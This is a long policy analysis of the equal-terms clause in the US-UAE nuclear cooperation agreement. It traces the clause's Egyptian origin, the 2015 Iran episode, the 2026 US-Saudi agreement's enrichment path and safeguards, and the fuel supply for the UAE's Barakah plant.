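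Independent inspectors still depend on the host government to let them in. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and in 2025 the IAEA could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium. An Emirati government determined to enrich could also shut inspectors out. But the IAEA would report the refusal to its member states, and a serious refusal would probably violate Article 10. The United States could then use its remedies under Article 13 without having to prove that a secret plant existed.

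## The equal-terms clause and its first test in 2015

The UAE had accepted stricter limits than any earlier American partner, and the United States might later offer one of the UAE's neighbours a better deal. The equal-terms clause, the last in the Agreed Minute, sets out what the United States must do if that happens.

### What the United States promised

In the clause, as the U.S. House of Representatives printed it, the United States "confirms" that the UAE's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East under a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), so "non-nuclear-weapon state" covers almost every other country.

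If the confirmation stops being true "at any time", the UAE may ask for "full details" of the better terms, and the United States must supply them. The UAE may also ask for talks, and the United States must consult it about "the possibility of amending this Agreement" so that the terms are equal again.

Both duties are limited. The United States must give details only as far as its own law and its agreements with the other country allow. If it has promised that country confidentiality, it could withhold the terms the UAE most wants to see. The duty to consult has no deadline, and the clause sets out no next step if the talks fail. The United States also does not have to raise the matter on its own initiative.

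Trade treaties often go further than the equal-terms clause. Under a typical most-favoured-nation clause, a country that cuts a tariff for one partner must cut it for the others too, without new negotiations. If the equal-terms clause worked that way, the UAE would be free to enrich uranium as soon as a neighbour got better terms on enrichment.

### Less than a right to renegotiate

Many commentators describe the clause as stronger than it is. In DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), the researcher Nour Eid described it as a reserved "right to renegotiate". The Arms Control Association (2026) wrote that the UAE "could renegotiate" its agreement. Menton wrote in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) that the agreement "permits revision" if a neighbour secures looser terms. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, suggested that other countries with 123 agreements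 might also have a right to renegotiate.

These descriptions are fair if "renegotiate" only means asking for talks, but the UAE could do that without the clause. Under Article 14, either government can request a review at any time, for reasons that include regional nonproliferation developments and the UAE's energy needs. Under the same article, the terms may "only be amended as agreed between the Parties". The equal-terms clause adds a right to information and gives the talks an agreed aim. American officials could hardly refuse to discuss a neighbour's terms with the UAE, but they would still be free to leave the agreement unchanged.

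The ban stays in force during any talks. If the UAE began building the centrifuge hall imagined earlier while still negotiating, the United States could treat the construction as a material violation of Article 7.

The UAE's best legal argument would rest on the opening confirmation, which uses the word "shall". If the United States gave a neighbour better terms and then refused to amend the UAE's agreement, the UAE could say this broke a binding promise. But the sentence after the confirmation covers unequal terms and provides only for information and talks, which suggests that the negotiators did not regard inequality alone as a breach.

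Even if it were a breach, Article 13 would not help the UAE, because the article's remedies do not cover this clause. The UAE could instead rely on the general rule of treaty law that a serious breach by one side may release the other. It would then have to explain why Article 17(3), which keeps the ban in force after the agreement ends, did not apply, and no judge would be available to decide the question.

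If Washington agreed to an amendment, it would have to follow much the same procedure as for a new agreement. The State Department must write a proliferation assessment for every "new or amended" agreement. The president must find that the amended text does not pose an unreasonable risk to American security, and Congress then has its usual 90 days to object.

To allow enrichment in the UAE, the two governments would have to delete Article 7, and the UAE would have to amend its Federal Law 6. If the UAE wanted an American-built enrichment plant using American uranium, the governments would also have to change the rule that such uranium be enriched outside the UAE, and lift the bans in Articles 3 and 4 on transferring enrichment technology and plants.

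Carty reads the clause differently, as an American promise not to give any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East better terms. That reading is closer to the opening confirmation, but it omits that the United States can also preserve equality by loosening the UAE's terms. The clause does not forbid a generous deal with a neighbour, though it makes one more awkward because the UAE can ask for the same terms.

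### The Egyptian model

American negotiators took the clause from a 1981 nuclear agreement with Egypt, where it arose from Egypt's rivalry with Israel. The United States had initialled identical agreements with the two countries in August 1976. Congress tightened the law on nuclear exports in 1978, so both texts needed revision. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reported that Egypt would accept the new conditions only if the United States guaranteed it equal treatment with Israel.

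Vance did not expect Israel to sign soon. The new law would have required inspections at all its nuclear sites, including the uninspected one at Dimona, which Israel had resisted before. He therefore proposed promising Egypt treatment "no less favorable" than Israel would receive under any later agreement. President Jimmy Carter had approved the plan by May 1979. Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1981 (Reagan 1981), and Egypt and the United States signed their agreement in June. By then the promise covered agreements with any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

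The final text of the U.S.-Egyptian *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* differs from the UAE's in several ways.

| | Egypt, 1981 | UAE, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms no less favourable than those of other non-nuclear-weapon states in the Middle East | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards no stricter than for any other state in the region | Yes | No such promise |
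| Right to details of a neighbour's better terms | No | Yes, with limits |
| Right to talks about restoring equality | Not in the clause | Yes |
| Enriching uranium with no American connection at home | Not banned | Banned |

The UAE's clause makes the same plain promise of equality as Egypt's, but also describes what happens if that promise fails. This gave the UAE a procedure that Egypt did not have, but it also makes a failure look like something the UAE accepted in advance.

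The Egyptian clause influenced American policy without Egypt having to invoke it. Blanchard and Kerr, citing a State Department official, wrote that it obliged the United States to make the UAE's agreement at least as strict as Egypt's. This requirement was easy to meet because the UAE had already volunteered for stricter terms. But it shows how such a clause can set minimum terms for later negotiations, which is how Blanchard and Kerr understood the UAE's version too.

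Egypt's agreement was still in force when the UAE's took effect in December 2009. Egypt had no general ban on enrichment and did not have to accept the Additional Protocol, so the UAE knowingly accepted less favourable terms on these points. The clause makes sense only if it protects the UAE against better terms in later agreements, and the phrase "may be accorded, from time to time" supports that reading.

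### Where the wording is unclear

The agreement does not define the Middle East. The term plainly covers Saudi Arabia and Iran but not South Korea or Vietnam, so the UAE has no claim under the clause when Washington offers either of the last two looser terms. Turkey is harder to classify. Blanchard and Kerr listed it among Middle Eastern governments with nuclear plans, and *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) also counted it as part of the region. But the State Department manages relations with Turkey through its European bureau, and Turkey belongs to NATO.

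Others also use "Middle East" loosely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), for example, has called Morocco a Middle Eastern nation. Turkey's agreement with the United States predates the UAE's, so whether Turkey counts as Middle Eastern would probably matter only if the two countries signed a new one. The UAE could then reasonably argue that the clause applied, but Washington could reject that argument.

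Israel raises a different problem because it is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The treaty still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, since only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. The clause's history also suggests that it covers Israel. Egypt wanted the clause because of Israel, and the clause would have been nearly useless to Egypt if it had excluded Israel.

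It is also unclear whether a neighbour's agreement counts once it is signed or only once it is in force. The clause compares the UAE's terms with those "accorded" to another state, and a government still waiting for Congress has not yet received anything it can use. Signed agreements can also be replaced before they take effect, as the UAE's own January 2009 agreement was. The right to details, however, covers improved terms "agreed with" another state, which could include a signed text. The most natural reading is that the UAE could ask for details after signature but could not claim unequal treatment until the agreement took effect. The distinction has little practical effect, because Article 14 lets the UAE ask for a review at any time.

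A neighbour might also receive only a conditional path to enrichment. The 2026 Saudi agreement, for example, requires a two-year joint study before the two governments decide whether enrichment should go ahead. Such a path still leaves a country better off than a ban on enrichment would, although an American official could argue that it is not a better term until someone approves a plant, since the clause concerns "effect" as well as "scope".

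The condition may matter less than it seems, because every 123 agreement, including the UAE's, gives the United States a veto over enriching American-supplied uranium. The larger difference is the UAE's ban on enrichment in Article 7. According to Menton, only the agreements with the UAE and Taiwan, out of 26 in place, meet the gold standard. A neighbour whose agreement had no such ban would be free under it to enrich uranium with no American connection, so its terms would be more favourable on this point even if they never mentioned enrichment. Matching a conditional path would give the UAE a study, but the United States could still refuse to allow a centrifuge plant.

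American negotiators could also argue that the two agreements are equal overall, because the neighbour accepted burdens that the UAE did not. The wording allows this argument, since "scope and effect" suggests comparing the agreements as a whole, although "improved terms" suggests comparing them term by term.

The UAE's clause probably covers only terms that the United States grants to the UAE's neighbours, although the text does not say so. The Egyptian clause refers to terms accorded "by the United States", but the UAE's version omits those words. Read literally, it might also cover a generous Russian or Chinese agreement with Saudi Arabia. But the United States could hardly promise full details of a contract between two other governments, and President Obama told Congress that the comparison was with terms the United States might grant.

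### The ambassador's phone call

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could keep enriching uranium under tight restrictions, while the UAE, a close American partner, could not enrich at all.

That September, Representative Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a congressional hearing about a phone call with Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador who had signed the 2009 agreement. Royce said Al Otaiba had told him the UAE "no longer felt bound" by the agreement. CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium* includes a fuller account that Royce gave the Associated Press in October. He said Al Otaiba had told him that America's "worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich" and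 that America's friends would now want it too.

Royce also conceded that Al Otaiba had not explicitly said the UAE was abandoning its commitments. Royce had taken the remark to mean that the UAE had the right to abandon them and was considering it. He opposed the Iran agreement and had repeatedly warned that it would set off a nuclear race in the region, so he had a reason to interpret the call as strongly as possible.

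The UAE did not deny that the call took place. Its embassy said only that the government "has not formally changed its views or perspective" on the agreement or its commitments, which did not rule out informal complaints. The State Department declined to comment.

Members of Congress had already been looking for signs of a request to reopen the agreement. On 3 September, two committee chairmen, Mac Thornberry and Devin Nunes, asked the administration whether any country with a 123 agreement had given notice that it intended to renegotiate because of the Iran deal. A week later, Representative Michael Turner asked Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, whether the UAE had contacted the United States about dropping its enrichment ban. Klotz said he had no knowledge of it. His answer is weak evidence that there was no request, since the UAE would more likely have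 contacted the State Department.

Al Otaiba very probably complained to Royce that the UAE had a worse deal than Iran, and may well have hinted that the UAE could reconsider. There is no good evidence that he announced a decision. Even if Royce remembered his words exactly, a private remark to a member of Congress was not a formal request to the US government and could not release the UAE from Article 7.

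### Why the Iran agreement did not trigger the clause

The clause did not cover the 2015 agreement with Iran, even though Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, because the United States neither concluded a 123 agreement with Iran nor allowed major American nuclear exports to it. Iran had built its enrichment plants against American wishes, and the 2015 agreement restricted its use of them. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

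The clause compares the terms of peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements, and the Iran agreement was a deal about sanctions and limits. An Emirati lawyer could have pointed to its annex on civil nuclear cooperation, which included help in redesigning a reactor at Arak, but a few joint projects do not make the deal a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. The lawyer could also have reasonably complained that it was unfair for the United States to accept in Iran what it forbade in the UAE, but the clause does not cover that complaint.

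Article 14 gave the UAE a better route. It lets either government request a review in response to regional nonproliferation developments such as the Iran agreement, but no request from the UAE has become public. A review would not have lifted the ban without American consent, and the Obama administration had little reason to consent while it was defending the Iran agreement against warnings that other countries would start enriching uranium.

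### What the UAE did next

On 31 May 2016, Al Otaiba answered the question in public at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. "We are not planning to change our position," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact* (2016). He added that the UAE liked "being associated with the gold standard" and had adopted it as a model for others. His answer was much clearer than the embassy's reply the previous autumn, and it fits the UAE's earlier wish to be seen as a responsible nuclear newcomer.

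In July 2016, Al Otaiba condemned Iranian missile tests and interference in other countries (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the One Year Anniversary*). The UAE also continued to complain of unequal treatment. Guzansky's *Iran Nuclear Deal May Ignite Arab Arms Race* reports that Al Otaiba later told a Carnegie conference that Iran had received a better nuclear deal than the UAE, because Iran had kept its enrichment programme while the UAE had given up the option to enrich.

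The UAE kept to the ambassador's public assurance. It did not build an enrichment plant, and later IAEA inspections found no sign of a secret one. This is modest evidence that the UAE keeps its word when it feels unfairly treated. The evidence is modest because in 2015 the UAE had no working power reactor and no enrichment industry of its own to protect, and breaking the ban would have endangered the foreign help it needed to finish its first plant. The comparison with Iran also became much weaker in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement, two years before the UAE's first reactor started up.

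## The 2026 US–Saudi agreement as a live test of the clause

In 2015 the UAE had a grievance over Iran but no claim under the equal-terms clause. It may soon have one because of Saudi Arabia, a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East that signed a 123 agreement with the United States in July 2026. Saudi Arabia did not give up enrichment or reprocessing, and it did not have to accept the Additional Protocol.

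*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. President Donald Trump announced the agreement on 22 July and sent it on 24 August to Congress, where it became House Document 119-191. Like the UAE's agreement, it would run for 30 years. The two governments had negotiated on and off for more than a decade, and earlier talks had stalled because Saudi Arabia refused the limits the UAE had volunteered.

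### A path to enrichment

The Saudi agreement leaves open whether Saudi Arabia will get an enrichment plant. Uranium that the United States supplies, or that American-supplied equipment produces, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a joint study, according to the text quoted by the Arms Control Association. The two-year study would start once the agreement took effect and would cover whether enrichment makes commercial sense, which technologies might suit Saudi Arabia, and how well the IAEA could inspect them. The two governments would then discuss whether to transfer a plant or the technology for one.

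A plant using American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 percent, which is enough for most power reactors. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study. Some research reactors use uranium enriched to 20 percent, but reaching that level takes the great majority of the work needed to reach 90 percent, which is bomb material.

Menton points out that nothing in the text obliges the United States to supply enrichment technology. It only "establishes a potential future pathway" to cooperation. Trump went further and posted that there would be "no enrichment of material!" The agreement doesn't say that, though he may have meant that he doesn't intend to approve any. The decision may fall to the next president, because if the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the study will end around December 2028, a few weeks before the inauguration.

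The consequences are less clear if the study recommends against a plant. Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia would then be free, after ten years, to enrich uranium alone or with another foreign partner. But Matthew Napoli, a senior official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, said in October that Saudi Arabia would breach the agreement if it tried to build an independent enrichment capability. He called this beyond dispute, according to the Egyptian news outlet Veto's *أمريكا تحذر السعودية من عواقب إقامة منشآت لتخصيب اليورانيوم* (2026).

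Napoli may have been relying on a clause in which Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for every part of its fuel cycle. Qualified Suppliers are companies with American licences or funding, or any others that both governments approve. Building a centrifuge plant without such a supplier would arguably break that promise. Both accounts could also be true if an unpublished side letter lifts the restriction after ten years.

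The answer affects the strength of the UAE's claim. If Napoli is right, neither country may enrich alone, and Saudi Arabia's advantage is the chance of a joint plant. If the newspaper is right, Saudi Arabia could be free to enrich alone in the late 2030s, while the UAE's ban runs until at least December 2039 unless the US and the UAE amend it. Either way, Saudi Arabia has a route to enrichment at home that the UAE lacks.

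| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching American-supplied uranium at home | Banned | Possible by written agreement after a two-year study |
| Enriching uranium at home with no American connection | Banned | Disputed: a breach, according to Napoli; reportedly allowed after ten years if the study does not support a joint plant |
| Highest enrichment level at a plant using American technology | No plant allowed | 5 percent, or 20 percent after a second study |
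| Reprocessing at home | Banned | No general ban, but US consent needed for American-linked material |
| Additional Protocol | Required before US exports | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Across the country, under the Additional Protocol | At sites of US–Saudi cooperation |

The closest precedent for the Saudi path is South Korea's 123 agreement, which lets South Korea enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a joint commission agrees. But the Arms Control Association notes that the South Korean plan under negotiation involves no American technology. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

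### Inspections at covered sites

Instead of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. The agency's board must approve the agreement, and it must be in place before any joint nuclear work begins.

Some of its terms resemble the Protocol's. Inspectors could visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on site, and take environmental samples at specific locations. Saudi Arabia would have to report its nuclear imports from the United States, describe its manufacture of equipment related to the agreement, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It would have to provide the first report within 180 days and update it every year.

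But the extra inspections would apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Suppose Saudi engineers were developing centrifuges in a workshop that held no uranium. The workshop would have to be on a covered site if it belonged to the joint programme, but if Saudi Arabia ran it alone somewhere else, neither the bilateral agreement nor ordinary safeguards would normally give inspectors access. In the UAE, the government would have to declare the same workshop and let inspectors visit.

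In a November 2026 brief urging the Senate to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association lists other gaps. Inspectors would have no access to uranium mines and mills, no right to sample over a wide area, and no assured access to undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would have to consult the IAEA on resolving it, but Saudi Arabia would not have to open another building.

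The UAE's serious claim to equal treatment concerns enrichment, and it has little to gain from demanding the same on inspections. Its Additional Protocol is a treaty with the IAEA, so it would stay in force even if Washington removed the requirement from the 2009 agreement. If the UAE then withdrew from the Protocol, it would lose the IAEA's broader conclusion, which it has spent years earning and publicizes.

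### The side letters

Two letters on carrying out the agreement went to Congress with the main text and remain classified. One reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers and may let Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies that offer better terms. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters probably also contain details about enrichment, including the reported ten-year wait.

The UAE therefore cannot tell from the public text exactly how its terms compare. Its right to "full details" under the equal-terms clause would be most useful here, but classification or a promise of confidentiality to Saudi Arabia could block disclosure. Washington could brief the UAE privately if Saudi Arabia agreed, and might prefer to do so rather than leave a close partner guessing.

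### Do the Saudi safeguards suffice?

Wright said the two Saudi agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). In May, the State Department had said only that the draft contained all the terms required by law (The Star, *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says*, 2026).

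The State Department's claim is much easier to defend than Wright's. Section 123 requires neither a ban on enrichment nor the Additional Protocol. A separate law for the 2020 fiscal year requires the president to report to Congress on why a new partner need not have the Protocol, and the administration sent that report in November 2025. Wright's claim is hard to reconcile with the UAE's agreement, which is stricter on both points.

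According to the administration's proliferation assessment, the bilateral safeguards provide "added confidence" against the diversion of nuclear material. That seems fair for the joint programme, where inspectors would get quicker access and more information than under ordinary safeguards. The assessment also relies on Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful use. Napoli said that any breach of the safeguards would immediately end cooperation.

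Supporters also argue that Russia or China would help Saudi Arabia on easier terms if the United States refused. The Arms Control Association is sceptical because both countries already have nuclear cooperation arrangements with Saudi Arabia and neither has supplied enrichment technology. Russia also prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so a Saudi fuel industry would reduce its sales.

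The critics mainly worry about what might happen outside the joint programme. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. A government that acted on that threat would probably build a secret plant rather than use the inspected one. Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, describes the legal requirements as a minimum. The United States had spent two decades trying to go beyond them by limiting the spread of enrichment and making the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear trade.

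Some reports suggest the United States could run the Saudi plant as a "black box", with American staff operating centrifuges that Saudi personnel could not examine. This would make the technology harder to copy. But Saudi regulators might need information about the plant, and the Saudi government could seize it if relations broke down. According to the administration's own assessment, Saudi Arabia also lacks comprehensive export controls, and Congress worried about the same weakness in the UAE in 2009.

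Some specialists take positions between support and rejection. Menton agrees with supporters that the gold standard is a misleading benchmark, because so few American agreements meet it, but considers the enrichment concessions unwarranted for a country whose nuclear programme has barely begun. In *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (Brookings, 2026), Robert Einhorn argues for approval with added protections.

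The bilateral safeguards are probably adequate for checking what happens to American fuel and equipment, but they are a poor substitute for the Additional Protocol in finding a secret programme.

This strengthens the UAE's case for equal treatment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include the United States, Russia and China, has non-binding guidelines that call for any recipient of enrichment technology to have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's board. American officials could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies, but "pending" implies that the Protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has refused it. The UAE has had one in force since 2010. If the United States does build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, it will struggle to explain why the UAE, which accepts more thorough inspections, cannot have one.

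### Trump's condition and the vote in Congress

On 23 July, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which the UAE, Bahrain and other countries recognised Israel. The nuclear agreement does not mention the Accords, and Trump sent it to Congress unchanged. His administration still said in August that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). Saudi officials have avoided arguing about the condition in public.

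The demand is therefore political, not a term of the agreement. Trump could enforce it by holding back export licences or refusing to agree to enrichment. But the demand would not give Washington a good answer to the UAE. If American officials said that Saudi Arabia had earned better terms by recognising Israel, the UAE could reply that it had recognised Israel six years earlier without getting those terms.

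Opponents in Congress have tried to block the agreement during its 90-day review. House Democrats announced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that on 1 December the two senators expected a vote late that week or early the next, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers.

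Opponents of the Saudi agreement now use the UAE's as their benchmark. Representative Brad Sherman, who wanted to delay the UAE's agreement in 2009, said Congress should approve the Saudi one only with "the same gold-standard safeguards" (WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*). As a senator, Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. He has since signed the memorandum recommending the agreement to Trump.

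The agreement was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026, but it was expected to take effect later that month, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the Congress that meets in January could make the agreement harder to carry out. For example, Congress could forbid nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until it accepts the Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress placed conditions on nuclear exports to China. Trump could veto a separate bill, so opponents would probably try to attach the conditions to legislation he needed.

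The UAE can therefore already ask about the Saudi terms, but its claim of unequal treatment will be stronger once the agreement takes effect, and stronger still if Washington approves a plant.

### What the UAE has said

The UAE has made no known public request for details or talks under the clause. Anwar Gargash, the diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, came closest to the subject on 21 October. He wrote on X that the UAE's experience with peaceful nuclear energy was a model that strengthened the region's security and prosperity, according to Al Bayan's *أنور قرقاش* (2026). He was responding to the IAEA's praise for how the UAE handled a power failure at its Barakah nuclear plant after the drone attack in May. He mentioned neither the Saudi agreement nor the equal-terms clause.

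Gargash's remark is slight evidence that the UAE means to keep its limits, because a government about to abandon them would have less reason to advertise its nuclear programme as a model. But he praised peaceful nuclear energy in general, and a country can enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Unlike Ambassador Al Otaiba in 2016, he gave no assurance that the UAE did not plan to change its position.

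The UAE could also be complaining in private. Its unhappiness about the Iran deal became public in 2015 only because a member of Congress described a phone call. When the Saudi agreement was announced, Reuters' *Why is a US-Saudi nuclear pact causing alarm in Washington* (2026) said it worried some states in the region, but the UAE may not have been among them.

The UAE has more reason to worry than it did in 2015. Saudi Arabia plans to build its first two large reactors at Duwaiheen, near the Emirati border. Iran attacked nearly every country in the region in 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* expects many of those countries to consider a nuclear deterrent. That is a prediction about governments in general, and Gargash said nothing to support it in the UAE's case. Still, an Emirati leader who wanted to keep that option open would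 now give up more by keeping the ban on enrichment.

### What the UAE could do next

The UAE could say nothing. The clause sets no deadline, so the UAE loses nothing by waiting while the Saudi agreement could still fail or change. Its silence so far is therefore weak evidence about its intentions. Continued silence after the United States had approved a Saudi plant would be more telling, because the UAE would be passing up a strong claim. A public promise to keep the ban whatever Saudi Arabia receives would be better evidence still, because breaking it would embarrass the UAE.

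Asking for details would be a small step, and the UAE could do it privately. It would show that the UAE takes the clause seriously and wants to know what its neighbour got, but it wouldn't show that the UAE wants to enrich uranium. Any careful government might ask, especially while two letters are still secret. American officials should be more concerned if the UAE asked mainly about centrifuge technology than if it asked about fuel supply or the terms for American companies.

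If the UAE then asked for consultations, the meaning of the request would depend on what it sought. The mildest request would be for a joint study like Saudi Arabia's. Washington could agree to that without promising an enrichment plant, and the UAE could tell its public that it had restored equality. The study might still require an amendment, because Article 7 also bans activities "relating to" enrichment. A request to remove the ban altogether would show that the UAE's commitment depended on its neighbours accepting similar limits.

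Even that request would not break the pledge, because the UAE would be using a clause that both sides signed in the same agreement as the ban. But it would weaken the popular view that the UAE gave up enrichment for good. The pledge would look more like a promise to stay within the limits for as long as the rest of the region did.

In return for the same rights as Saudi Arabia, Washington could also insist that the UAE accept the same obligations, including a preference for approved suppliers. That might be awkward for the UAE, which bought its reactors from South Korea. Congress would also have to review the amendment, and the incoming majority is unlikely to welcome a second enrichment agreement in the Gulf.

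These obstacles make it more attractive for the UAE to keep the ban and trade its claim for firmer fuel guarantees, security commitments or easier access to American technology. Washington upgraded the UAE's export-control status in the same month as the Saudi signing, but the timing alone does not show that it did so to compensate the UAE for the Saudi agreement.

The UAE could also ask for a share in any Saudi enrichment plant, or a contract to buy fuel from it. Article 7 would not stop the UAE from owning a stake in a plant in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has said it wants to export nuclear fuel, and the UAE is a neighbour with reactors to supply. The United States and Saudi Arabia would both have to agree, and the UAE would have to trust a regional rival with part of its fuel supply.

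A trade of this kind would leave the ban intact and might make it more durable, since the UAE would have a new reason to honour it. It would also suggest that the UAE sees its restraint as something to exchange for benefits. The UAE could still be reliable as long as the United States kept providing those benefits, but Washington would have less reason to expect the same restraint if they stopped.

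## What the Barakah plant shows about keeping the pledge

When Ambassador Al Otaiba complained about the Iran deal in 2015, the UAE was still building its first reactors. It now has four, at Barakah in the west of Abu Dhabi emirate, and they supply about a quarter of its electricity. Senator Feingold had predicted that any country relying on nuclear power would eventually want to secure its own fuel, but the UAE still buys all its enriched uranium abroad. How much this shows about its commitment to the pledge depends on what it would have gained by enriching uranium itself.

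### A Korean plant with American roots

In December 2009, the month the 123 agreement took effect, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) chose a South Korean consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build the plant. The deal was worth $20 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE awards nuclear fuel contracts*.

The APR-1400, the Korean reactor used at Barakah, is based on American technology. Nuclear Engineering International's *UAE secures Barakah fuel deal* describes the units as a Combustion Engineering design, after the American company whose technology South Korea licensed and developed. The United States controls the transfer of such technology to other countries, so South Korea probably needed its consent to sell the reactor. American firms also needed the 123 agreement before they could supply major parts. Without American cooperation,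 the UAE might have had to choose a different reactor.

This American link can bring Barakah's used fuel under the Article 6 veto and help keep the enrichment ban in force after 2039, though the ban does not depend on the link.

Construction began in 2012. The planned dates below come from ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012), and the actual dates come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

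| Reactor | Planned start | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2017 | April 2021 |
| Unit 2 | 2018 | March 2022 |
| Unit 3 | 2019 | February 2023 |
| Unit 4 | 2020 | September 2024 |

Each reactor was roughly four years late. Together they can produce about 5,600 megawatts, and The Week's *Where is UAE's Barakah nuclear plant* (2026) reports that they save about 22 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. The operator, Nawah, is a joint subsidiary of ENEC and KEPCO, so a foreign company helps run the plant.

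### Where the fuel comes from

Making reactor fuel takes four steps. Miners extract uranium and process it into a concentrate. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas, and an enrichment plant enriches it. A factory then makes the enriched uranium into pellets and loads them into long metal rods, which it bundles into fuel assemblies.

ENEC opened a competition for the first three steps in July 2011. In August 2012 it announced six contracts, worth about $3 billion, to cover the first 15 years of operation. It has since added a second maker of fuel assemblies and, as TRENDS MENA's *ENEC, Kazatomprom ink pact* reports, a uranium supplier in Kazakhstan.

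| Step | Suppliers announced in 2012 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Uranium One (Canada), Rio Tinto (UK), Tenex (Russia), Areva (France) | Kazatomprom (Kazakhstan) |
| Conversion | ConverDyn (US), Tenex, Areva | |
| Enrichment | Urenco (UK), Tenex, Areva | |
| Fuel assemblies | KEPCO Nuclear Fuel (South Korea) | Framatome (made in the US, still in testing) |

Fuel supply was more concentrated than the list suggests. Tenex was contracted to supply about half of the enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply*, and for years a single Korean company made all the fuel assemblies.

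ENEC first sought a domestic remedy by inviting bids, before the fourth reactor started up, for a factory in the UAE to make fuel assemblies. It stressed that the factory would not involve enrichment or reprocessing (World Nuclear News' *Tender launched for UAE nuclear fuel plant*). Article 7 would allow the factory because it does not ban plants that make ordinary uranium fuel. If the factory handled loose uranium, though, inspectors would have more to track than they do with finished assemblies.

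In July 2025 ENEC agreed to buy complete assemblies from Framatome, a French company with a factory in Washington State. Framatome had made the first test assemblies by November, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome makes first nuclear fuel assemblies for Barakah*. ENEC will test them in a reactor before using the design commercially. The ban affects even this routine work, since engineers would need American agreement to cut open a used test rod and examine its condition.

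Buying American-made fuel could also prolong the ban if the two governments treat the used assemblies as subject to the agreement. A government planning to escape the ban in 2039 would have a reason to avoid it. ENEC may not have considered this when it chose Framatome, so its choice is only slight evidence of the UAE's intentions.

### If a supplier stopped delivering

A gas-fired power station shuts down soon after its gas supply stops, but a reactor holds more than a year's worth of fuel, and operators replace only part of it at each refuelling. If deliveries to Barakah ended, each of the four units would keep running until it needed new fuel, and longer if ENEC had a reserve. ENEC may have built up a stock, since Tenex was due to start deliveries in 2014, six years before the first reactor joined the grid. It may also have postponed deliveries, because its contracts let it vary the volumes.

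An American cut-off alone would do little immediate harm to the fuel supply. ConverDyn was the only American company in the 2012 contracts, and Tenex and Areva could also convert uranium. The greater danger would be South Korea joining in, because it makes the fuel assemblies and helps run the reactors. The 2009 agreement does not oblige South Korea to join, but the country is a close American ally, and the reactor it sells uses American technology.

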